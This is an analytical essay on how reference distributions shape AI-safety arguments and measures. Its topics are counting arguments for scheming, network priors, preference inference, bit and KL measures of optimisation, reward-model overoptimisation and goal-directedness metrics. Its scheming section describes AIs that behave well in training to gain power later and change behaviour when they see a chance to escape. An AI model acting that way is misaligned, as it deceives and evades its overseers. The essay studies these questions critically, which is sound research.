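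| Function | Functions counted equally | Random weights, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| x₁ or x₂ | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| x₁ alone; x₂ alone | 1/16 each | 1/8 each |
| x₁ and not x₂; x₂ and not x₁ | 1/16 each | 1/8 each |
| The other ten, including exclusive-or | 1/16 each | 0 |

The choice of what to count matters most when more than one function fits the training data. If the data cover every input except (1, 1) and match exclusive-or, they also match "x₁ or x₂". Counting functions equally gives each a probability of 1/2, but a single threshold unit that fits the data always computes "or", because it cannot represent exclusive-or. If we count programs, the probabilities depend on the language. The two functions are equally likely in a language with a command for each, but in one where exclusive-or takes four more bits than "or", its probability falls to 1/17. A larger network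 can represent both functions, and how often it learns each depends on its design, its starting parameters and the training method.

### The counting argument for scheming

The same problem arises with goals that fit the training data equally well. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith thinks that much of the case for expecting schemers depends on some version of a counting argument. The strict version runs as follows.

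1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it pursue that goal later.
3. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith describes this version without endorsing it, and prefers a "hazy" one. In that version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason training would avoid it. A related argument is that schemers can have simpler goals, since nearly any goal can motivate scheming. Carlsmith finds this less persuasive, partly because the gain in simplicity seems small.

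Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that both versions rest on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour any. They show that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers from 0000 to 9999, and 19,999 possible sums. If a network learned 992 of the answers and then behaved like a function drawn at random from all those that fit these answers, it would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, but in practice networks learn to add.

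Trained networks usually generalize well, even though they can also represent solutions that fit the training data and fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks classified the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. The same kind of network scored 98.5% when trained normally.

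This is a convincing objection to giving all functions equal weight. But it doesn't show that training avoids schemers, because a schemer would also correctly answer new test problems that resemble the training data. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting an argument for scheming can't justify such a low figure, and their direct evidence against scheming is only a short list of biases that might make it hard to learn. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape.

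Belrose and Pope also question whether there are goals to count. The argument seems to assume that an AI's goal is a separate component that training could fill with almost anything. They regard goals as descriptions of behaviour, and see little reason for training to produce such a component. If they are right, a count of goals has no clear meaning. One could still ask how often trained models seize power when they can, because that question is about behaviour.

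### Counting parameters or programs instead

In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that a counting argument should not be about functions. He gave the example of points that lie on a line. Only one line fits them, but many programs draw that line, because a short program leaves room for extra bits that do nothing.

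For example, suppose every program has exactly 1,000 bits. If drawing the line takes 100 bits, the other 900 can take any value, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs draw it. If memorising the points takes 600 bits, 2⁴⁰⁰ programs memorise them, whatever they do elsewhere. Programs that draw the line are therefore 2⁵⁰⁰ times as common, although far more functions pass through the points without being lines. Counting programs of a fixed size thus favours short descriptions, so one commenter called the counting and simplicity arguments "two sides of the same coin".

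This version avoids the absurd prediction about arithmetic, but the case for scheming then depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose one program pursues the intended goal, and each of N scheming programs is k bits longer. The schemers have more total weight only if N is greater than 2ᵏ. With 1,000 schemers, the odds are 31 to 1 in favour of scheming if k is 5, but 33 to 1 against it if k is 15.

Belrose and Pope's side of the discussion also objected that weighting programs by length is a substantive assumption, and that results about universal machines may not apply to neural networks. Hubinger answered that he had used universal machines to show an error in their reasoning, and that they weren't his reason for expecting deception. But his earlier talk is hard to read as a count of parameter settings. In it, he used Christ to represent an AI that has exactly the intended goals built in, and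 Martin Luther to represent one that looks those goals up. He said there is "essentially only one" Christ but several Luthers, whereas in a real network many parameter settings would produce either kind of AI.

Running time also matters, because a schemer has to track both the truth and the story it is telling, which takes more computation. The speed prior penalises this extra computation, while Solomonoff's prior ignores it. The commenter who linked counting with simplicity thought the penalty might be tiny, and added that deception needs planning ability, which anyone discussing very capable AI already assumes.

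| What is counted | What the case for scheming would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functions, equally | Training picks any function that fits the data with equal probability | Networks would then almost never generalise |
| Parameter settings | Schemers take up more of the parameter space than other models with high reward, and training finds models roughly in proportion to the space they take up | Nobody has measured the space taken up by schemers |
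| Runs of training | Most realistic runs end in schemers | One must run them and be able to recognise a schemer |
| Programs, by length | Schemers' total weight is greater, and networks have similar preferences | The weights depend on the language and may ignore running time |

The post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) argues that such arguments depend on the space in which one counts. A commenter replied that friendly goals are rare in almost any reasonable space. The author answered that this is itself a counting argument about spaces, and added that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution has made legs common among intelligent animals. This comparison shows that a selection process can make a rare property common, but not that AI training does so for friendly goals.

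### The prior that networks have

Researchers can measure how likely random parameters are to produce different functions, at least in small networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of a network's parameters the function the network computes. Drawing the parameters at random gives a probability distribution over these functions.

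Their network had seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, so there were 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew up to 10 billion parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies fitted a rule in which the r-th most common function has a probability proportional to 1/r. By this rule, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all functions were equally likely. The common functions were all simple by a measure based on data compression. If the rule is extended to every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but they could confirm only about 10 of these from their sample.

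Changing the distribution of the parameters had little effect on the overall curve, but some choices of reference matter more. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites 2025 work by Mingard and others in which moving networks into a "chaotic" regime weakened their bias towards simple functions and made them generalise worse.

Training starts from random parameters but then changes them. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether training preserves the bias of random parameters toward some functions. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce errors on small batches of examples. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts, stopping each when it made no errors on the training data. They then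 compared how often the copies gave each set of answers to the test questions with the probabilities expected from drawing parameters at random and keeping only settings that fit the training data.

The two sets of probabilities agreed closely across several types of network and datasets of images, film reviews and radar signals. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map is the main reason networks generalise, and that the training method makes smaller differences. Their evidence is limited because they estimated the random-draw probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and because the tasks had only two possible answers.

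Later experiments conflicted. In a 2024 study with at most 32 training examples, random networks that fitted the data did worse on new examples than networks trained with SGD. A study with much more data found that typical random networks that fitted the data did about as well as SGD-trained ones, or better. Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile these results using small image classifiers in which every weight was either +1 or −1. Random sampling would take far too long to find weights that fit hundreds of images, so they used a method from physics that explores the weights while estimating how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The table shows test accuracy for their basic network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

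| Training images | Digits: typical random solution | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical random solution | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow. Across three network designs, two datasets and two versions of gradient descent, the gap in accuracy shrank in all 12 comparisons as the number of images rose from 30 to 300, but it grew again in four of them from 300 to 600. The conclusion also depends on how one measures the gap. On digits, the random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained network with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Random parameters therefore approximate training much better than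 random functions do, but not exactly.

For larger networks, nobody can sample solutions directly. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead estimate the volume of parameter space that behaves almost like a given trained network. A uniform measure can make this volume infinite, because some parameters can take any value without affecting the outputs. They therefore weight parameter settings by the distribution used to set the starting parameters for training. They estimate that the chance of drawing a network that behaves almost like Pythia 31M, a small language model, is about one in 10^360,000,000, equivalent to 1.2 billion bits. The method tends to underestimate the volume, and they don't know how close its estimates are to the truth.

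They also compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one. By the end of training, the poisoned network took up less of the parameter space, and they could detect the difference even on training images where the two behaved alike. This is perhaps the closest evidence on schemers, which also behave well in training and badly elsewhere. But the poisoned network learned to fail on ordinary images because the researchers rewarded failure, whereas a schemer would be pursuing a goal. None of these studies measured whether scheming takes up more or less of the parameter space than honest behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

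### Inferring preferences from behaviour

A simplicity prior has a similar problem when an AI tries to learn what a person wants. People make mistakes, so the AI has to work out both their preferences and their irrationality. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that simplicity alone can't separate the two.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents preferences, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly must find a pair with p(R) = π. Consider someone who sets an alarm for six every morning and then stays in bed until eight. The following pairs all predict this behavior exactly.

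| Explanation | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plans ahead, but gives in to sleepiness | High for getting up early |
| Indifferent | Follows the routine whatever the reward | Always 0 |
| Perfectly rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in the routine, 0 for any other |
| Perfectly irrational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in the routine, 0 for any other |
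| Ordinary with signs reversed | Treats every reward as its negative, then acts like the ordinary planner | Low for getting up early |

The three explanations in the middle are degenerate because they merely restate the behaviour, yet they are nearly as short as any explanation can be. Applying p to R produces the policy, so describing the policy takes at most a few more bits than describing the shortest matching pair. Describing each degenerate pair takes only a few more bits than describing the policy.

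An ordinary explanation probably takes many more bits. It has to specify how strong each bias is, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures and for one person over time, so the policy alone doesn't determine them. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but if it is right, and the ordinary explanation needs 1,000 bits beyond the policy while a degenerate one needs 100, the prior favours the degenerate one by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰. More observations wouldn't change this, since both explanations already predict everything the person does.

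The mistake could lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann note that without assumptions about the planner, an AI can't rule out a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

One could reply by choosing a language in which the ordinary explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such languages exist, but their result covers any language that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few bits. A better reply is that the reversed explanation, which they treat as comparable in length to the ordinary one, may be enough longer to matter. If the reversal adds 10 bits, the prior favours the ordinary explanation by about 1,000 to 1. Simplicity might therefore distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite, if the ordinary explanation really is shorter, but it would still favour the degenerate explanations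 over both.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour. The observer has to assume that people usually know their preferences and report them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and argue that people must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

A common assumption is that people choose better actions more often but make random errors. This fails when errors are systematic. In the alarm example, the AI would conclude that the person prefers to sleep. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is more promising to start from this assumption and let the planner adapt to the observed behaviour. A prior learned from human judgements, such as one from a language model, might also favour the ordinary explanation, because people explain each other's behaviour that way. It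 would do so by including people's normative assumptions, along with any mistakes in them.

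## Choosing the default distribution when measuring optimisation in bits

An observer who knows or assumes a system's preferences can use Yudkowsky's measure to calculate, in bits, how strongly the system steers the world towards them. The score is −log₂ of the probability, under the default distribution D, of doing at least as well. The second best of eight equally likely outcomes therefore scores 2 bits, and each halving of the default probability adds one bit. An action that can lead to several outcomes scores the average over them.

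### A tidying robot

Suppose a robot tidies a room that would otherwise be tidy with probability 1/2,048. The robot scores log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. If a cleaner comes half the time, the default probability of a tidy room is about 1/2, and the robot scores about 1 bit for the same work.

| Default | Probability of a tidy room | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No robot, and a cleaner half the time | About 1/2 | 1 bit |
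| No robot and no cleaner | 1/2,048 | 11 bits |
| The robot is there, but its motors move at random | One in a million, say | 20 bits |
| Each of ten objects lies in one of 100 places at random, and only one is right | 10⁻²⁰ | 66 bits |

Each default suits a different question. Someone deciding whether to buy the robot should use the default that includes the cleaner. Someone comparing two control programs for the same robot should use the default with random motors, because it keeps the robot's body and removes only the control. The last default represents ignorance rather than a forecast, since objects don't end up spread evenly around a room.

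A plain count of outcomes also depends on which outcomes are listed. If we add 1,016 physically impossible outcomes, all worse than the eight above, the second-best outcome scores 9 bits instead of 2. A default distribution that gives the impossible outcomes zero probability avoids this.

A system that merely draws from the default distribution still averages 1.09 bits if there are eight equally likely outcomes, and 1.44 bits, or one nat, if outcomes vary continuously. A single score of 1 or 2 bits is therefore very weak evidence of optimisation.

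High scores, like low disaster rates, are hard to check by experiment. To support a score of about 11 bits with 95% confidence, we would need to run about 6,000 trials without the robot and never find the room tidy. A score of 21 bits would take about 6 million such trials. Scores higher than that depend almost entirely on someone's model of the default distribution.

### Whether the score depends on the observer

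Yudkowsky describes the score as how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if they assumed that no optimisation process existed. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer". For example, someone who fully understands a robot that tidies a room would not be surprised to find the room tidy.

Another commenter replied that the measure was always meant to be relative to a prior that assumes no optimiser. Learning how the robot works doesn't change how often the room would be tidy without it, so the score stays at 11 bits. Becoming more certain that the room would be untidy without the robot raises the score.

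This answers the objection as stated, but an observer who could perfectly predict the world without the robot would give a tidy room a probability of 0 or 1, so the robot would score either infinity or zero. Any score in between requires some uncertainty about the default. A controlled experiment that sets up the same messy room many times, with and without the robot, can make that uncertainty less dependent on the observer. But the experimenter still has to decide what may vary between trials, such as whether the cleaner comes.

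The AI theorist Abram Demski raises a harder objection, using an example of Yudkowsky's in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. Suppose there are ten junctions with three possible turns each, and only one route works. If the default is a friend who turns at random, arriving scores log₂ 3¹⁰, or about 16 bits. But the visitor gives arrival a probability of perhaps 99%, and using the visitor's beliefs as the default would make the score almost zero.

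To build the default, the visitor must forget only that the friend is trying to reach the airport, and must still know that the friend can drive. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would first need a way to detect agents. If so, the measure would be useful for checking a suspected agent, but not for finding one. The tidying robot avoids this difficulty because people can see where it ends and can remove it. They can do neither with a goal-seeking process inside a neural network.

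Other objections concern what the score should mean. A commenter imagined two buttons, one of which brings about the best possible world while the other produces a taco. If the default distribution is over outcomes, pressing the first button scores as far more optimisation, though both are equally easy to press. That score would credit the agent with the work of whoever built the button. *Measuring Optimization Power* contains a possible solution, which is to compare a plan with a measure over all available plans. If the default is to press either button at random, choosing the better one scores 1 bit.

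Human judgements of difficulty also assume a default distribution. Yudkowsky notes that people consider a solution probable if they find it obvious, even when a chimpanzee would struggle to find it, so they underrate machines that find such solutions. The measurement also depends on the unit of counting. Relative to random moves, the chess computer Deep Blue optimises every game afresh, whereas its programmers did their work once.

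A further criticism is that the score resembles a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. Suppose we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 times. Whether an outcome is evidence for an optimiser depends on how probable it is with and without one, so we need a second distribution, over the outcomes an optimiser would produce.

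### Scores that use utility

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, a system that always achieves the middle one scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A system that achieves the worst or the best with equal probability averages 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is 2 rather than 3.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers replacing the default probability of doing at least as well with a share of default expected utility. Utility is measured from the worst outcome, and the score is −log₂ of the share that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, the best outcome provides 4/7 of the expected utility and scores 0.81 bits. But adding an outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero raises its score to 1.58 bits.

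The post says that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but under the formula, the score approaches Yudkowsky's original one, here log₂ 3, as the imaginary outcome gets worse. The criticism still holds, since an outcome that never happens shouldn't affect the score.

A follow-up from August 2023 lists six conditions that a utility-based measure should meet.

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
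- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number has no effect.
- Adding the same number to all utilities has no effect.
- The score is zero when expected utility is the same as under the default.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- If an agent chooses between two actions at random, its score is the weighted average of their scores.

The follow-up proves that a measure meets all six only if it is expected utility itself, shifted so that the default scores zero and rescaled. One example is

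(E[u under the action] − E[u under D]) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are two fixed outcomes, the first better than the second. People call this an impossibility result because of a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should be interesting and tell us more than expected utility does. The theorem doesn't show that the six conditions contradict each other. Someone who is content with a rescaled gain in utility can have all of them.

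The conditions about expected utility can also be disputed. One reader imagined someone who wants only money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, taking it shows more optimisation under the fifth condition, even though the robbery is harder. This is a flaw only if the measure should capture how difficult a result is rather than how desirable it is. Yudkowsky's measure meets only the two conditions about rescaling and the one about averages.

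Scott Garrabrant, another AI theorist, proposed a measure that gives up the condition about averages. When an action improves on the default, it scores

min KL(D ‖ P′)

where the minimum is over every distribution P′ with at least the action's expected utility. This is the least disturbance to the default that would do as well. If the robot also repaints the walls, the paint earns no credit, because a smaller disturbance achieves the same tidiness. When an action makes things worse, the score is minus the smallest disturbance that would restore the default expected utility.

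The next table shows these measures for a robot that succeeds 99% of the time, where a tidy room has utility 1 and an untidy one has utility 0. It also includes a simple alternative, the gain in utility divided by the standard deviation of utility under the default.

| Measure | Default: tidy once in 2,048 times | Default: tidy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's | 10.9 bits | 0.99 bits |
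| Gain in expected utility | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 45 | 0.98 |
| Garrabrant's, KL(D ‖ P′) | 6.6 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Garrabrant's with the order swapped, KL(P′ ‖ D) | 10.8 bits | 0.92 bits |

Changing the default divides Yudkowsky's score by 11 but only halves the gain in utility. Logarithmic scores depend heavily on how rare success would be under the default, so they are informative when the default is well known but unreliable when it is a guess.

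The order of the KL divergence also matters. In Garrabrant's order, a robot that never fails scores infinity under both defaults, because D gives an untidy room some probability and P′ gives it none. Under the first default, reducing failures from 1% to 0.1% adds 3.3 bits in Garrabrant's order and 0.2 bits in the reverse order. Garrabrant's order therefore mostly rewards reliability, while the reverse order mostly rewards achieving something rare.

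### Bits relative to a goal

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) also measures optimisation in bits, but builds its reference distribution from the utility function u. This distribution, the goal model G, has G(x) proportional to 2^(u(x)). An efficient code for G gives shorter strings to more desirable states of the world, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the world in that code.

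The robot's utility is 1 for a tidy room and 0 for an untidy one, so G gives them probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Describing the tidy room takes 0.58 bits and the untidy one 1.58, so tidying saves 1 bit. Doubling the utilities leaves the preferences unchanged but changes the probabilities to 4/5 and 1/5, so tidying saves 2 bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that these bits are just units of utility. Wentworth acknowledges that each set of preferences corresponds to a family of goal models, one for every scale. The definition does not use the default distribution, so the saving does not indicate how surprising a tidy room is.

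The equivalence is more useful as a way to interpret expected utility maximisation. The average description length equals the entropy of the world's distribution plus that distribution's KL divergence from G. If the agent can't change the entropy, maximising expected utility means making the world's distribution as close to G as possible.

Two papers instead build the default into the definition of an optimiser. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), an optimiser takes a level of power, a value function and an initial distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. At zero power it returns the initial distribution unchanged. The agent's initial distribution must have full support, so that no state is ruled out from the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a uniform distribution over policies and describes optimisation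 pressure as how far the agent may depart from it. It proves that, for a suitable proxy reward, an agent under light enough pressure improves on present performance, whereas a sufficiently capable maximiser causes a catastrophe unless the proxy is specified in enormous detail.

In these definitions, power and pressure are settings of the model, so nobody has to measure them. The reference distribution still matters when applying the results. Light pressure on a uniform distribution over policies leaves behaviour mostly random, which is a very different starting point from a trained model or a human.

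### Divergence from the initial policy

Research on language models usually measures optimisation by KL(π ‖ π_init), the divergence of the optimised policy from the initial one, which is also used as a penalty in training. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives a simple case. If a system keeps sampling until a reply falls in some set S, the divergence is −log of the probability that the initial policy assigns to S. When S contains every reply at or above a quality threshold, this is also Yudkowsky's score for a reply exactly at the threshold.

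For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the initial policy by replacing each reply with its rank u, the fraction of the initial policy's replies that score lower. The initial policy's ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, this equals log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, it is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats.

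This derivation assumes that replies never tie and that no single reply has a positive probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that without these assumptions the formula is only an upper bound. Its simplest example has two equally likely replies, one better than the other. However large n is, selection can at most make the better reply certain, which takes log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The table compares the formula with this case and with Yudkowsky's average score, all in nats.

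| n | Formula | Exact KL with two equally likely replies | Yudkowsky's average score, continuous ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 3.38 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 7.49 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.69 | 11.6 |

The values in the last column are higher than those from the formula, even though both use the same default distribution, partly because Yudkowsky's measure gives one nat to a single random draw. A figure in nats therefore needs to be reported with both the name of the measure and the reference distribution.

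The formula is accurate for long, varied replies. If no reply has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, or about 0.0005 nats when n = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The formula can be very inaccurate for yes-or-no questions or short numerical answers. For these, Beirami and colleagues propose estimates based on ε, the initial policy's probability of the selected reply. The simplest is log((1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε), whose average is never below the true divergence. With ε = 1/2 and n = 16, it gives the correct value of 0.69.

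### Why equal divergence is not equal optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this measure to study how optimising a proxy reward affects the true one. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored the outputs.

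The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves fitted

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and here β has nothing to do with the strength of a penalty. The best-of-n formula came from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxy models had a smaller β relative to α, so more optimisation was possible before the gold score fell.

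KL divergence was thus a good measure of optimisation within one method but not between methods, since reinforcement learning needed much more KL both to raise the gold score and to make it fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, and OpenAI had already warned that "not all nats are equal".

KL divergence counts every change in behaviour, whether or not it affects the reward. Suppose an initial policy makes 20 independent choices of style, each with probability 1/2, that don't affect the reward. Fixing all of them takes 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, whereas making a one-in-a-thousand exploit certain takes only 6.9 nats. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, so it can accumulate many irrelevant changes, while best-of-n only reweights replies by their rank.

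When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak. Garrabrant's measure gives a reason to prefer this comparison. It is the smallest KL divergence from the default that achieves at least the same expected reward. For a fixed default and reward, it therefore increases with the proxy score and ignores changes that don't raise that score. To compare training methods, researchers can report the proxy score beside the KL divergence, or convert the proxy score into the smallest divergence that could have produced it.

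Later work still measures optimisation by KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It measures true reward by how often GPT-4 prefers the model's replies to human ones. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL. Beirami and colleagues also cite theoretical results showing that best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL, at least in the limit. If so, most of the extra KL in reinforcement learning comes from changes that do little to raise the proxy reward. The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, so their constants are a poor guide to current systems, but the argument against comparing nats across methods doesn't depend on the model.

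### Goal-directedness relative to a random policy

Measures of goal-directedness estimate how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for a policy π and a utility function as

MEG(π) = max over κ of E[ Σ log( π_κ(a) / (1/|A|) ) ]

The sum runs over the policy's decisions, and |A| is the number of actions available at each. π_κ is the most random policy with a given level of success at the goal, which κ sets. MEG is thus the average log ratio between two predictions of the system's actions, one from the best-fitting model of a goal-seeker and one from a uniformly random policy.

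In the main example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the goal-seeking model predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for the random policy. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats, and so does one that always avoids it, because the utility function predicts its behaviour equally well.

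MEG compares two predictions of the behaviour that occurred, so it avoids the criticism made of Yudkowsky's score, that it resembles a p-value. But the uniform reference brings back another problem, because it depends on how one lists the actions. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and the mouse always goes right.

| Actions on the list | Random chance of going right | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1/2 | 0.69 nats |
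| Left, walk right, run right | 2/3 | 0.41 nats |
| Walk left, run left, right | 1/3 | 1.10 nats |

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail can affect the score and that the choice of variables matters even more. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would be uninformative.

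A random policy is also a weak baseline. Yudkowsky's post gives the example of a coin that always lands heads. Thirty heads in a row give 30 bits of evidence against a fair coin, but "the coin always lands heads" explains them without a goal. A stricter test would replace the uniform policy with the best explanation that doesn't mention a goal, such as a habit or a fixed rule. MEG doesn't include this comparison, so a high score shows only that the goal predicts the behaviour better than chance.

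MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a grid of 40 squares where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. When they used the method to select the utility function too, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one it had.

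Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their example of a mouse seeking cheese, random and optimal behaviour are indistinguishable if there is no cheese or if every path leads into a black hole. An observer also has to decide whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If two mice react to each other, the observer's model must include assumptions about what each expects the other to do. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

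The examples without cheese are weaker than they seem, since a score of zero is reasonable when behaviour can't provide any evidence. The point about specifying the goal is stronger, and it also applies to Yudkowsky's measure, which requires a preference ordering. But a measure that is relative to a model can still be useful, as long as people who compare scores use the same model.

### Capability and the optimal policy

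MEG is low for a system that tries hard and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by adding a second reference. Their score is

(actual reward − random reward) / (reward with full use of the agent's abilities − random reward)

so 0 means no better than random and 1 means that the agent does everything it can. In one task, a model measures blocks with a noisy instrument and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. The researchers first test how accurately the model measures a block when that is its only task. They then simulate towers built with measurements of that accuracy to estimate what the model could achieve.

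If random towers average 15 cm and the model could reach 17.5 cm but builds 17 cm, it scores 2/2.5 = 0.8. If the lower reference were instead a careless builder who measures each block once and averages 16.5 cm, the same model would score 0.5. For a given agent, the formula is a shifted and rescaled expected utility, which is the form that the 2023 theorem leaves and that its seventh condition rules out as uninteresting. The score is still informative here because both ends of the scale have been measured.

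Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025, which are now old, scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. The method also requires tasks that divide into separately testable abilities, and a score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the optimal policy as its reference instead. Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids towards a goal, then calculated the share of its moves that were optimal and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its policy and the optimal one. This divergence is the average of each distribution's KL divergence from the midpoint between the two, so, unlike KL, it stays finite when the agent makes a move that the optimal policy never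 makes.

The agent did worse on larger grids and on those with more walls, so distance from the optimal policy reflects the grid's difficulty as well as the agent's effort. In grids with a key but no door, where the key was useless, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Comparison with a random policy would have hidden these mistakes, because the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs.

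Arghal and colleagues assume that the optimal policy chooses uniformly at random among equally good moves. An agent that always takes the same one of two such moves makes no mistakes, yet its divergence from this policy at that point is 0.31 bits, out of a maximum of 1. In open grids, which have many shortest routes, some of the measured divergence may therefore come from the agent consistently favouring certain equally good moves. Comparing the agent with the nearest optimal policy, instead of the most random one, would remove this part of the divergence.

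## Testing how far a result depends on its reference

Changing the reference almost always changes a score, but it doesn't always change the conclusion. The following procedure tests whether it does.

1. State the claim, such as "policy A has moved less than policy B", and what the reference is for: trust, a forecast or ignorance.
2. List the references that a reasonable person could defend for that purpose, preferably before seeing any results.
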